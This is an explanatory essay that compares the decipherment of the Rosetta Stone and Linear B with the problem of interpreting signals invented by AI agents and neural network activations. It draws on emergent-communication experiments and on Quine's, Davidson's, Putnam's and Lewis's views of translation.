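# Interpreting invented signals when no translation exists: the Rosetta Stone problem for AI agents and neural networks

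## What is missing when there is no Rosetta Stone?

The Rosetta Stone is a broken slab that members of Napoleon's expedition to Egypt found in 1799. It carries the same priestly decree of 196 BC in hieroglyphs, in demotic (the everyday Egyptian script of the time) and in Greek. Nobody had read either Egyptian script for about fourteen centuries. Scholars could read the Greek, so they knew roughly what the Egyptian had to mean before they could read any of it.

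The name "Rosetta Stone" now stands for any key to an unknown code, but artificial intelligence (AI) research has produced codes without a key. AI agents, programs that act to achieve a goal, invent signals for each other when engineers train them to cooperate. Within a single neural network, each layer passes numbers to the next. Neither the signals nor the numbers come with a translation. The question is what can replace the missing bilingual text, and how much of the code's meaning would still be uncertain.

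Even with the Greek beside it, the Egyptian text took more than twenty years to decipher, and scholars began with the royal names. A foreign king's name sounds much the same in any language, and Egyptian scribes drew an oval ring, called a cartouche, around the names of kings. Thomas Young, an English polymath, found the cartouche containing "Ptolemy" and used it to work out the sounds of several signs. In the early 1820s Jean-François Champollion compared that cartouche with others and worked out that hieroglyphs mix signs for sounds with signs for ideas. The royal names provided anchors, meaning links between signals and what they refer to that the interpreter knows independently of the decipherment. Parallel data, which are pairs of expressions in two languages already known to mean the same thing, provide many anchors at once.

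### How Linear B was read

Linear B is a script found on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece. The archaeologist Arthur Evans dug up the first large find at Knossos in 1900, and for half a century nobody could read the tablets or say what language they recorded. In *The Decipherment of Linear B*, Chadwick (1958) compares the case with two others. Old Persian was written in an unknown script, but the language turned out to be largely intelligible through a related one. Etruscan is written in a form of the Greek alphabet, so anyone can sound it out, but no known language is close enough to explain the words, and a large collection of inscriptions has not made up for that. With Linear B, both the script and the language were unknown, and scholars usually thought such a case hopeless without a bilingual text.

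Several people tried anyway. Around 1950, the German scholar Ernst Sittig counted the signs in the non-Greek inscriptions of Cyprus and matched them to Linear B signs by frequency and shape. He was certain of fourteen of the resulting sound values, but only three were right, because he had wrongly assumed that the two languages were related.

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, got further with a narrower aim. Between 1943 and 1950 she studied how the signs were used, without trying to work out their sounds. She noticed, for instance, that the word before the total at the foot of a list had two forms, one for men and certain animals and the other for women and certain other animals, so the language marked gender. She also found words that recurred with different endings. *The Decipherment Process*, from the University of Cambridge, shows what such endings reveal, using the Italian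 for "good", *buono* and *buona*. A syllabic script, with one sign per syllable, would spell these bu-o-no and bu-o-na. The last signs differ but share a consonant, and a reader can infer this without knowing which consonant it is.

Michael Ventris, a London architect, extended this into a grid, in which signs in one row shared a consonant and signs in one column shared a vowel. Palaima (2017) records that Ventris credited Kober with the first systematic analysis. By September 1951 his grid had five vowel columns and fifteen consonant rows. It recorded which signs were alike but gave no way to pronounce a word. Much later, work on machine translation reopened the question of whether patterns alone could suffice, given enough text.

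Ventris got the sounds from outside the tablets. In 1952 he supposed that one sign was a plain *a*, because it began so many words and a bare vowel in a syllabic script appears mostly at the start. He took two more values, *na* and *ti*, from similar signs in the script of ancient Cyprus, which scholars could already read. The sign in the grid's *na* row and *ti* column then had to be *ni*. He also guessed that certain words that often headed lists of goods were names of Cretan towns. The BBC's *Alice Kober* calls this a sensible guess, because palace records are full of place names and place names change little over centuries. Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, which the script would spell a-mi-ni-so. Exactly one word on the tablets had *a* and *ni* in the right places. That word supplied *so*, and through the grid *so* turned another word into ?o-no-so, which was almost certainly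 Knossos.

As Ventris assigned more sound values, more words became readable, and they were Greek. He had expected a language like Etruscan, and he introduced the note in which he tried Greek as "a frivolous digression". An independent check came from A. E. Cowley, who had argued in 1927 from position alone that two words on lists of women meant "boys" and "girls", though he could not tell which was which. With Ventris's values, they read as early forms of the Greek words for boy and girl. In 1953 a newly found tablet from Pylos, on the mainland, showed a drawing of a three-legged vessel and the numeral 2 beside the word ti-ri-po-de, which matches *tripode*, the Greek for "two tripods".

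So the decipherers had anchors other than a translation: pictures of horses and wheels next to words, numerals that added up, Cypriot signs, town names that stayed in use after the towns' records were lost, and eventually a whole language that Chadwick and others knew well. Etruscan shows how much knowing the language helped.

### Signals that agents invent

Researchers who want to watch a code emerge mostly use the referential game, which descends from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender learns which of several things is the target and sends a message, and a receiver must use it to pick out the target. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) distinguishes this from the reconstruction game, where the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must reconstruct what the sender was shown.

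Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, ran an early and much simplified version with photographs. They collected pictures of 463 everyday concepts such as cat, apple and car. In each round a program selected two pictures of different concepts and made one the target. The sender, a small neural network, was given both pictures, always with the target first, and produced a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver, a separate network, was given only that symbol and the same two pictures in random order, and chose one. Both networks scored 1 if the receiver chose the target and 0 otherwise.

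Both networks begin with random settings, so the sender's choice among the numbered symbols gives the receiver no useful information, and the receiver is right about half the time. After each batch of rounds, a reinforcement learning rule adjusts both networks to make choices that led to a reward more likely. Suppose the sender happens to use symbol 7 slightly more often for animals, and the receiver happens to choose animals slightly more often when it receives symbol 7. The pair then wins slightly more often, and training strengthens both tendencies. No one tells the sender which symbol it should have used. An emergent language is a set of signals that agents develop in this way, without being taught, because it helps them succeed.

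The symbols started with no meaning, but the agents started with a little information derived from human labels. They received each picture as a list of numbers from a vision network that had already been trained on such labels.

In this version of the game, every pair of agents chose correctly 99 or 100 per cent of the time, but their codes differed widely. One design of sender, which compared the two pictures feature by feature, used as many as 58 of its 100 symbols. A simpler design never used more than two, which was enough because it only had to tell one picture from one other. Lazaridou and colleagues tried to find out what the symbols stood for by grouping the objects by the symbol each one most often triggered, then comparing the groups with 20 human categories such as weapon and mammal. They scored each grouping by its purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category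 in their group. The best code scored 46 per cent. The two-symbol codes scored about 20 per cent, still above chance, and on inspection seemed to separate living things from the rest, with a good deal of noise. The human categories gave the experimenters a reference for interpreting the symbols, but the match was loose, and they could not have worked out from the success rate which kind of code a pair was using.

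Other agents send vectors, which are lists of real numbers, instead of separate symbols. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied such agents in *Translating Neuralese*, and suggested the name "neuralese" for this sort of language. They describe two cars that cannot see each other and have to cross the same junction without colliding. The cars might report their coordinates at every step, or they might only announce when they enter and leave. A reader could tell which at once if the messages were in English. Andreas and colleagues point out that a translator of neuralese has no parallel data and no bilingual speakers who could produce any. Pairing the messages that a person and an agent send in the same situation would not be enough, because the person might mention where the car is while the agent signals that it is about to brake, and the two messages could be mistaken for translations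 of each other.

Agents and people share the situation itself, so much of this research relies on grounding, which means tying a signal to things or situations in the world rather than to other signals. The most direct way is to teach agents some known meanings during training. In a further experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the sender alternated between playing the game and learning to name objects with 100 ordinary labels. Purity rose to 70 per cent. When the target was something the sender had learned to name, it used exactly the right label 47 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent by chance. The researchers then trained agents on a different set of pictures, most of which showed none of the labelled objects, and asked people to guess the target from the sender's word. People were right in 68 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance. The sender used "dolphin" for a picture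 of open sea, and all ten people who saw the word picked the right picture. Communication succeeded, but the word's meaning had drifted from the one the sender was taught, so someone who had only the message log and looked up "dolphin" in the list of labels would have got the picture wrong.

The word "neuralese" has also changed meaning. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, traces several uses since 2017, most of them about signals that people cannot read or cannot trust. The research agenda *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) gives a strict definition for models that reason before they answer. Such a model uses neuralese if its internal numbers can loop through part of the network any number of times without being turned into words or other discrete units. Written text that has become gibberish does not count. The looser sense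 reached the news in September 2026, when a report said that OpenAI had built its Astra model to do more of its reasoning internally. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the alarm among safety researchers and OpenAI's reply that Astra is not a neuralese model. In the broad sense that covers most of these cases, neuralese means messages or reasoning in a network's own vectors or codes, which people cannot read directly. This sense does not include agents giving private meanings to plain English words.

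### Signals inside one network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Later layers receive only these vectors, not the text, so an activation serves as a message from earlier layers to later ones.

A network's activations have no dictionary for the same reason that the sender's symbols had none. Training adjusts the network until its final output improves, and nobody specifies what any activation along the way should stand for. This is clearest in models that feed an activation back in as the next input instead of writing out a reasoning step. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that the vectors in such a model get no direct supervision, and *Ulterior Motives* (2026) that they have "no inherent textual interpretation".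 The two problems combine in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2026), where language-model agents send each other their internal states directly, so that one model's activations are the messages another model receives.

### What the interpreter has, and what may not be there

Anyone who studies these signals has much more material than a scholar of inscriptions. Antigone Journal's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) stresses how much the search for patterns depends on the quantity of text. Kober had to work from the few tablets in print, while Lazaridou and colleagues could generate 10,000 new games just for testing.

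They also knew the circumstances of every message, which a decipherer may never recover. Chadwick translates a tablet from Pylos that lists fourteen women, slaves of the priestess "on account of sacred gold". The words are clear, but nobody knows which priestess this was, what the gold was for or what transaction the scribe was recording. The scribe knew these things and was not writing for strangers. By contrast, the record of a referential game includes both pictures, which one was the target, the symbol sent and the receiver's choice.

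The largest advantage of studying a network is that researchers can experiment on it. Ventris could test a hypothesis on more tablets, but he could not hand a palace official an altered one and watch which storeroom the man went to. Experimenters routinely run this kind of test on networks. They can swap one symbol for another and see which picture the receiver picks, or overwrite an activation and see how the output changes, as *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* does with its model's vectors.

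People interpreting an invented signal may lack concepts shared with its makers, which the epigraphers working on Linear B could largely take for granted. The scribes counted women, pigs and chariot wheels and lived in towns that had names, so Ventris could safely assume there were towns when he looked for a town name. An invented signal may not divide up the world as people do. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), which reports pilot experiments with the referential game, warned that agents can win the game with a code that doesn't match the meanings found in natural language. Andreas and colleagues add that an agent restricted to English might still choose to say something different from what a person would say in its place. A symbol might track the brightness of one corner of a picture, or some mixture of shape and texture that no language has a word for.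 Some of a network's signals may therefore have no short translation, whereas the Linear B tablets turned out to be in Greek and had a correct translation to find.

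## Why does success at a task not settle what a signal means?

A simple referential game might have four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. In each round, the sender sees one object and sends two characters, each a 0 or a 1. The receiver then has to pick that object out of all four. Two characters make four possible messages, so the pair can win every round if the sender gives each object its own message and the receiver has learned which message goes with which object. The red circle can have any of the four messages, the red square any of the remaining three, and so on, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes that all earn full reward.

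| Object | Compositional code | Parity code |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 00 | 00 |
| red square | 01 | 01 |
| blue circle | 10 | 11 |
| blue square | 11 | 10 |

In a compositional code, each part of a message stands for one attribute of the thing described. In the one above, the first character gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In the parity code, the first character still gives the colour, but the second is 0 for the red circle and the blue square and 1 for the other two objects. The second character therefore indicates whether the object fits the pairing of red with circle and blue with square. No human language has a word for that property, which is neither a colour nor a shape. The receiver can still identify the object, because it is a circle when the two characters match and a square when they differ.

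Codes like this outnumber the compositional ones. For every object to have its own message, each character must split the four objects into two pairs, which it can do only by colour, shape or parity, and the two characters must use different splits. Eight of the 24 possible codes use colour and shape, and in the other 16 one character carries the parity. Training does not produce all 24 equally often, but the reward does not favour the eight compositional codes.

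An interpreter who knows only that the agents always win cannot tell which code they use. A full record of objects and messages would reveal the code, but a partial record can mislead. Someone who studied only the red objects would conclude that a 0 in second place means "circle" and a 1 means "square", and would then misread the shape of every blue object.

Suppose that training includes only red circles and blue squares, and that the sender uses 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Every round then fits both the reading that 0 means "red" and the reading that it means "circle". This is called underdetermination, when several incompatible interpretations fit all the evidence equally well. A longer record of the same game would not help, but showing the sender the two missing objects, a red square and a blue circle, would. If 0 means "red", the sender will use 0 for the red square and 1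 for the blue circle. If 0 means "circle", it will do the reverse. It might also use 1 for both, if 0 means only "red circle", or 0 for both, if 1 means only "blue square". Training never rewarded any of these responses over the others, so the choice may depend on accidents of the network's design and starting settings.

### Invented codes in a small world

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found such differences in trained agents. Their game, Task & Talk, has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent, A-Bot, sees an object. The other, Q-Bot, sees only a task, such as "colour and shape", and must report those two attributes. Q-Bot sends a symbol and A-Bot replies. After a second exchange, Q-Bot guesses. The researchers trained the agents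 on 80 per cent of the objects and kept the rest for testing. In all three versions of the game, the agents reached a perfect score on the training objects.

In the first version, each agent had 64 symbols. A-Bot mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a code for the object. A filled red triangle had at least two such codes, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1. The agents had no established codes for objects they had not encountered in training, and Q-Bot got both attributes of those objects right only 25.6 per cent of the time.

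The researchers then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for Q-Bot and twelve for A-Bot, exactly enough for one word per attribute and one per value. Q-Bot instead used its first symbol to tell A-Bot which two attributes it needed, and A-Bot used its two replies together to pick out one of the sixteen possible combinations. The second reply could not be interpreted without the first, much as the second character of the parity code does not identify a shape until the reader knows the colour. Accuracy on unseen objects rose to 38.5 per cent.

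A compositional code appeared only when the researchers limited A-Bot to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. A-Bot could no longer tell which round it was in, so each reply had to make sense on its own. Q-Bot now used one symbol to ask for colour, one for shape and one for style. A-Bot's symbol 1 meant "blue" in answer to the colour question and "triangle" in answer to the shape question. Accuracy on unseen objects reached 74.4 per cent.

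This result was partly due to the small number of possible objects. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) gave agents objects with two to four attributes and up to 100 values for each. When the set of possible objects was large enough, agents handled almost all unseen combinations, even with no limit on memory. Yet some codes with more than 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations scored close to zero on a measure of whether each position in the message tracks a single attribute. Success on new objects therefore rules out a code that gives each object an arbitrary serial number, but it does not show that the parts of a message stand for the attributes people would name.

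More recent work has found ways to make compositional codes more likely. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), two agents that each saw part of a sequence of frames developed a compositional code in 54 per cent of runs, and four agents did so in all 80 runs. A single sender with as many possible messages as the four together did so in only 7 of 20. *CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) first trains agents to break images down into basic concepts and then to combine those concepts into descriptions. In some cases the agents could describe new images without further training. These methods give an interpreter more reason to expect a compositional code, but a perfect score is still compatible with other codes.

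### Photographs and noise

The experimenters in Task & Talk had built the objects, so they knew every attribute a symbol could be about. Nobody has such a list for photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues in two versions. Both agents saw the same two pictures in the first version, and different pictures of the same two concepts in the second. The second version should have pushed the agents towards naming kinds of things, since the sender might have to signal "beaver" while looking at a different beaver from the receiver's.

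After training, the researchers replaced the picture data with random numbers, which contained no beaver or other object for a symbol to name. Agents from the same-picture game still chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, and agents from the different-picture game 87 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured which pictures each agent represented as similar. In the same-picture game, the sender's and receiver's similarity scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), but each agent's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with those of the vision network that supplied the picture data. Two photographs of avocados were close together in that network's output (0.82, where 1 is the maximum) but far apart for the sender (−0.27). The network scored a cabin in a field and a telephone at 0.02, while the sender represented them as nearly identical (0.94). When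 the researchers switched the target from one noise input to the other in a pair, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. The sender seems to have been comparing the two inputs, using a symbol to mean something like "the one with more of this", which a dictionary with one object per symbol could not capture.

The agents' success on noise, together with the avocados and the telephone, makes it hard to read the symbols as names of things. Success on noise alone does not prove that the agents ignored the objects in photographs, since a person who sorts pictures by subject could also sort noise by brightness if asked to. The different-picture game gave a slightly better result, in that pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, became somewhat more alike for the sender.

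Several groups have since repeated the noise test. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained agents to find a photograph among 128, where chance is 0.8 per cent. In some pairs, sender and receiver saw identical copies of the target. In others, the researchers cropped, recoloured and blurred the pictures at random, so the two agents saw different versions and could not rely on exact pixel values. When tested on noise, agents trained on identical copies scored 43.4 per cent, or 84.7 per cent if they shared one vision network, while those trained on altered pictures scored exactly at chance. Many of the symbols used by the agents trained on altered pictures also matched recognisable groups, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark. Yet these agents did worse on real photographs, at about 82 per cent against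 91 to 93 per cent, so choosing a code by success rate would have favoured the one that was harder to interpret.

Other results are mixed. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) found that agents built on pre-trained vision networks performed at chance on noise. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues also used a pre-trained network, but their agents communicated about noise better than chance, even with a penalty that kept the agents' representations close to the network's. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify why their results differed. Dessì and colleagues also point out that a score at chance is weak evidence of human-like meanings, and they went on to compare their agents' symbols with object labels.

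### Why the reward allows this

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) gave a mathematical reason for these results in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*. They proved that in the standard referential game, where the other candidates are drawn at random, the best reward a sender can reach depends only on how often it uses each message, not on which things share a message.

Suppose the sender describes one of the four objects with a single character, and the receiver must choose between that object and one other drawn at random. The receiver has to guess only when both objects have the same message. If P(m) is the share of rounds in which the sender uses message m, the chance of this is the sum of P(m)² over all the messages. With two messages used equally often, that is ¼ + ¼ = ½. The chance is the same whether the character carries colour, shape or parity, so the receiver's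 success rate can't show which one it carries.

Fewer codes work well in a reconstruction game, where the receiver must reproduce the target, if near misses earn partial credit. If the four objects sit at the corners of a square, with colour along one side and shape along the other, a message that means "red" leaves two neighbouring corners, and the receiver's best guess is the point halfway between them. A message that gives only the parity leaves two opposite corners, and the best guess is the centre of the square, which the receiver could have guessed without a message. Ben Zion and colleagues prove more generally that the best codes for this game group things that lie close together.

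This result has two limits. If the sender can give every object its own message, the receiver can reconstruct everything exactly, and the parity code is again as good as any other. The result also depends on the measure of distance the researcher chooses. If the researcher had drawn the square with colour along one side and parity along the other, the objects that share a parity message would be at neighbouring corners, and those that share a shape message would be at opposite corners.

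The proof shows that agents can win with arbitrary groupings, but it doesn't show that they will end up with them. In the researchers' experiment with pictures of shapes, groups formed by agents from the referential game varied about 18 per cent less than random groups did. Groups formed by agents from the reconstruction game varied about 48 per cent less.

### "Gavagai"

Philosophers set out the problem long before anyone trained such agents. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess, then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes when the speaker agrees. After enough tests, the linguist can be fairly confident that the speaker agrees in the same situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine regards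 this much as ordinary induction, where the linguist may be wrong but there is a right answer.

Quine doubts that the linguist can settle what the word "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so anyone who points to one also points to the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the local expression for "is the same as". If the expression does mean that, gavagais are rabbits. If it means "is a stage of the same animal as", the same answers show that gavagais are rabbit stages. The linguist can therefore keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of the other expression. Quine concludes that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers would say in any situation and still contradict each other,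 and that there is no "objective matter to be right or wrong about".

Indeterminacy goes further than underdetermination. In the case of "red" and "circle", the interpreter could have found the answer by checking how the sender responded to a red square. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that Quine thinks there is nothing to know beyond a certain point, rather than something the interpreter has failed to learn.

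Quine admits that he cannot offer two complete rival manuals for a real language, because the second would take as much work as the first. "Rabbit" and "rabbit stage" can plausibly be exchanged in a few sentences, but it is less certain that the adjustments would work out across a whole language. He also limits the evidence to observable behaviour, because he is interested in the usage that a community shares rather than one person's wiring. Researchers who study networks need not accept that limit. Quine does, however, consider a bilingual whose nerves contain a fixed way of matching the two languages. He answers that another bilingual could match them differently and still speak each language in just the same way.

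### Charity, permutation and natural properties

One way to narrow the choice is to assume that speakers mostly make sense. Quine recommends a version of this, holding that a translation that makes people say something absurd is probably wrong. His student Donald Davidson made this principle of charity the basis of all interpretation. We cannot work out what people mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean, so we must start by assuming that most of what they say is true by our own standards.

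Agents that win nearly every round deserve some charity because their messages must be accurate about something, but the principle of charity does not determine what that is. In a world of only red circles and blue squares, every message is true whether 0 means "red" or "circle". Charity may also mislead an interpreter who assumes that the agents notice what people notice, as the noise experiments show. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson accepted that rival interpretations would remain. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

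Hilary Putnam's permutation argument shows how to produce rival interpretations of the same true sentences. Suppose "A" names the red circle, so "A is red" is true. If we swap the red circle and the blue square throughout the interpretation, "A" names the blue square, and "red" applies to the blue square and the red square. The sentence is still true, and so is every other sentence that was true before, provided that the swap is applied to all the words. So no list of true sentences, however long, can fix what the words refer to. The 24 codes are a small example. They differ only in which object goes with which message, so a log that contained only messages, each equally common, would fit all of them.

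The obvious reply to Putnam's argument is that "A" refers to the red circle because the red circle causes people to say "A". Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence, and that a permutation can reinterpret "causes" too. Many philosophers object that the causing itself is supposed to fix the reference, whatever anyone says about it. The reply looks right for experiments on agents, because showing a sender the red circle and recording its message is an event, not another sentence to interpret. If Putnam's argument does succeed, it applies to English as well, so it is no special obstacle to translating an agent's code into English.

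David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble each other. In his view, if two interpretations fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, the correct one assigns the more natural properties. Rabbits are a more natural kind than undetached rabbit parts, so "gavagai" means "rabbit". Lewis took naturalness to be part of what makes an interpretation correct, not just a sensible way of guessing which one is.

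Simplicity probably can't do the same job without a theory of natural properties, because how simple a property seems depends on the language used to define it. Parity seems complicated in English because English has to define it through colour and shape. A language with words for colour and parity would have to define shape as whether the two agree in the fixed pairing, so shape would seem complicated instead. Quine accepts the rules linguists use to choose between translations, such as taking the shorter word to mean the whole animal, as long as nobody mistakes them for facts about the speakers.

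What is simple for a network also depends on its task. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) wrote two codes by hand for objects with two attributes, each numbered from 1 to 31. One code sent the two numbers. The other sent their difference and their sum, wrapping round at 31 like hours on a clock, so that each symbol mixed both attributes. When a receiver had to report the attributes, it learned the plain code in about 5 passes through the data and the mixed code in about 20. When it had to report the difference and the sum, these figures were reversed. In both tasks, accuracy on new combinations was 97 per cent when the code matched the task and under 10 per cent when it did not. Lewis's answer may be right about people, who have largely the same senses and interests, but an agent's task can reward it for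 signalling a property that people never name.

### Which gaps evidence can close

An experimenter can test two readings of a signal against each other if there is a situation where they predict different messages or choices. A red square can distinguish "red" from "circle", and changing the pictures' brightness can distinguish "beaver" from "the brighter picture". Most of the gaps in the experiments above can be tested this way. These gaps also matter most in practice, because an interpreter who picks the wrong reading will make wrong predictions when the agents meet something new.

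Another method is to change the messages themselves, though this takes some care. In the parity code, the shape of the object the receiver picks depends on both characters. Changing only the second character can hide this, because it always changes the shape and leaves the colour alone, as if that character named the shape. Changing the first character reveals it, because both attributes change at once, with 00 picking out the red circle and 10 the blue square. Chaabouni and colleagues changed the messages of a trained pair that used three symbols for two attributes. When they kept only the third symbol and shuffled the others, the receiver still got the first attribute right 89 per cent of the time. With only the second symbol, it got the second attribute right 68 per cent of the time. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but combining it with either of the others raised accuracy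 on the matching attribute to 100 per cent. It settled cases that the other two left ambiguous, which the agents' success rate could not have shown.

Such tests cannot settle every disagreement about meaning. One interpreter might say that the second character of the parity code stands for parity, and another that it stands for shape, with the digits reversed for blue objects. They would agree on every message and every choice. Only evidence from the sender's internal workings could support one description over the other, for example if the network worked out the shape first and then reversed the digit. On Quine's view, even that evidence could not decide between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". But if two readings agree in every possible situation, choosing the wrong one will never cause a translator to make a wrong prediction.

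## What can be learned about a signal before translating it?

Alice Kober showed that Linear B marked gender without knowing how to pronounce any of its signs. People who study invented signals can do similar work before they choose between interpretations. They can check whether a signal affects anyone who receives it, look for the units that make it up, and measure how regularly those units vary with the things described.

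### Whether anyone is listening

In a referential game, the receiver cannot beat chance without using the message, so a high success rate shows that the message matters. Success is weaker evidence when agents can also observe their surroundings and earn rewards without help. For these settings, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages vary with what it sees or is about to do. Positive listening means that a message changes what the other agent does. Lowe and colleagues found a case where agents signalled even though no agent was listening.

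In one experiment, two agents played a game with payoff tables. In each round, both agents saw how much each of them would earn from every combination of actions, exchanged messages without penalty, and then acted at the same time. When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When the researchers drew new payoffs for every round, which made it harder for each agent to predict the other, the agents seemed to use their messages to announce their next actions.

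The researchers measured this with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The formula compares how often a message x and an action y occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated. If an agent takes two actions equally often and always sends a different message before each, its messages carry 1 bit of information about its action. Messages sent at random carry no information about it. In the game with four actions, the score was 0.51, well above the score for random messages.

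Lowe and colleagues then trained agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived. The score barely changed, at 0.49. They also altered the messages in the original setting. In about 98 per cent of games with four actions, this had almost no effect on how the receiving agent acted.

The signalling was a side effect of the networks' design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Choosing good actions required those layers to sort the payoff tables by the best action, so any message computed from them tended to follow the same sorting. Even when the researchers left the message part of the network untrained, the score was 0.43. With separate networks for actions and messages, it fell to 0.12. The listeners had little need for the messages, since the payoff tables predicted the other agent's action almost as well. Someone with a log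 of these games could have compiled a plausible dictionary, with entries like "message 3: I am about to take action 1", even though the listeners didn't use the messages.

To detect whether an agent is listening, researchers need to intervene on the messages it receives. Lowe and colleagues warn against cutting the channel, because a network that has never received a blank message may fail for that reason alone. They prefer to substitute other messages that the sender might have sent and hold the rest of the situation fixed. Averaging over situations can hide listening. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other chooses the reply that earns it the highest payoff against that action. The best reply to the same announcement will be one action under some payoffs and the opposite action under others. Over many rounds, the announcement and the reply will look unrelated,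 although the second agent relied on the announcement every time.

Two agents may listen to each other and still not share a language. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) put two agents on a five-by-five grid with two items. Each agent could see the score of only one item, and both had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At every step, each agent sent one of four symbols. Trained pairs succeeded in 98.7 per cent of test games. When the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, success fell to 6.5 per cent.

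Each agent had learned to send one code and understand another. It had no reason to learn to read its own messages, because it never received them. *Emergent Language* calls such a setting asymmetric and suggests that the agents have separate codes rather than a common language. A dictionary compiled from one agent's messages would not help in reading the replies. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found two remedies. When agents also played with copies of themselves during training, they succeeded with copies 96.8 per cent of the time. Training three agents together in changing pairs worked nearly as well, at 94.4 per cent, probably because an agent with several partners does best if everyone uses one code.

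The same experiments showed that a message log can leave out some of the information that passes between agents. The researchers trained some agents without messages and tested them in games where both items had high scores, so that neither agent could guess the answer from its own item. These agents succeeded in 40 per cent of the games when they could not see each other and 60 per cent when they could. Agents that had messages but could not see each other succeeded in 85 per cent. The agents without messages were apparently getting information from each other's movements, which someone studying only the symbols would miss.

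### Where one unit ends and the next begins

A message of four symbols might contain four words, two words or one. In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris proposed a way to find word boundaries in speech from the sounds alone. Many more sounds can follow a complete word than can follow part of one. Harris's procedure therefore counts how many different sounds could come next at each point in a sentence, and places a boundary wherever the count is at least as high as at the points on either side. *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* illustrates this with "he's quicker". If 14 sounds could follow the first two sounds, 29 could follow the first three and 29 could follow the first four, a boundary would go after the third sound, which completes "he".

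Later versions replace the count with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next character is. The entropy after a string s is −Σ P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s), where P(a | s) is the share of cases in which character a follows s. In written English, entropy is close to zero after a "q", because a "u" nearly always follows. Entropy tends to fall as a string gets longer, so a rise suggests a boundary.

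This method doesn't require knowing what messages mean, so it can be used on messages that nobody can read. But it also divides random strings into segments. *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* therefore tested the segments using games whose objects the researchers had designed. If the segments were something like words, objects with more attributes should produce messages with more boundaries, and attributes with more possible values should produce more distinct segments. The segments should also match the objects' attributes better than single characters do. The agents' languages failed all three checks.

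Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, attribute this to the usual reward, which in effect treats every possible message as equally natural. They gave the receiver a model of which messages to expect and rewarded the sender for being predictable as well as informative. The resulting segments were more meaningful.

Failing to find segments does not prove that a code has none, because these methods look only for units that are unbroken runs of characters. In English "sang", the "a" that marks the past tense sits inside "s_ng", and Arabic constantly forms words this way. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) tried Harris's method and another that repeatedly merges common pairs of characters on 50 small samples of verb forms from Spanish and 50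 from Arabic. At best, these found meaningful segments in 76 per cent of the Spanish samples and 8 per cent of the Arabic ones. The test of what counted as meaningful was also weak. It compared the segments with single characters and accepted any ratio above 1, but with the merging method, a code of random messages had a ratio of 8.3, higher than the 7.8 for a perfectly regular artificial code.

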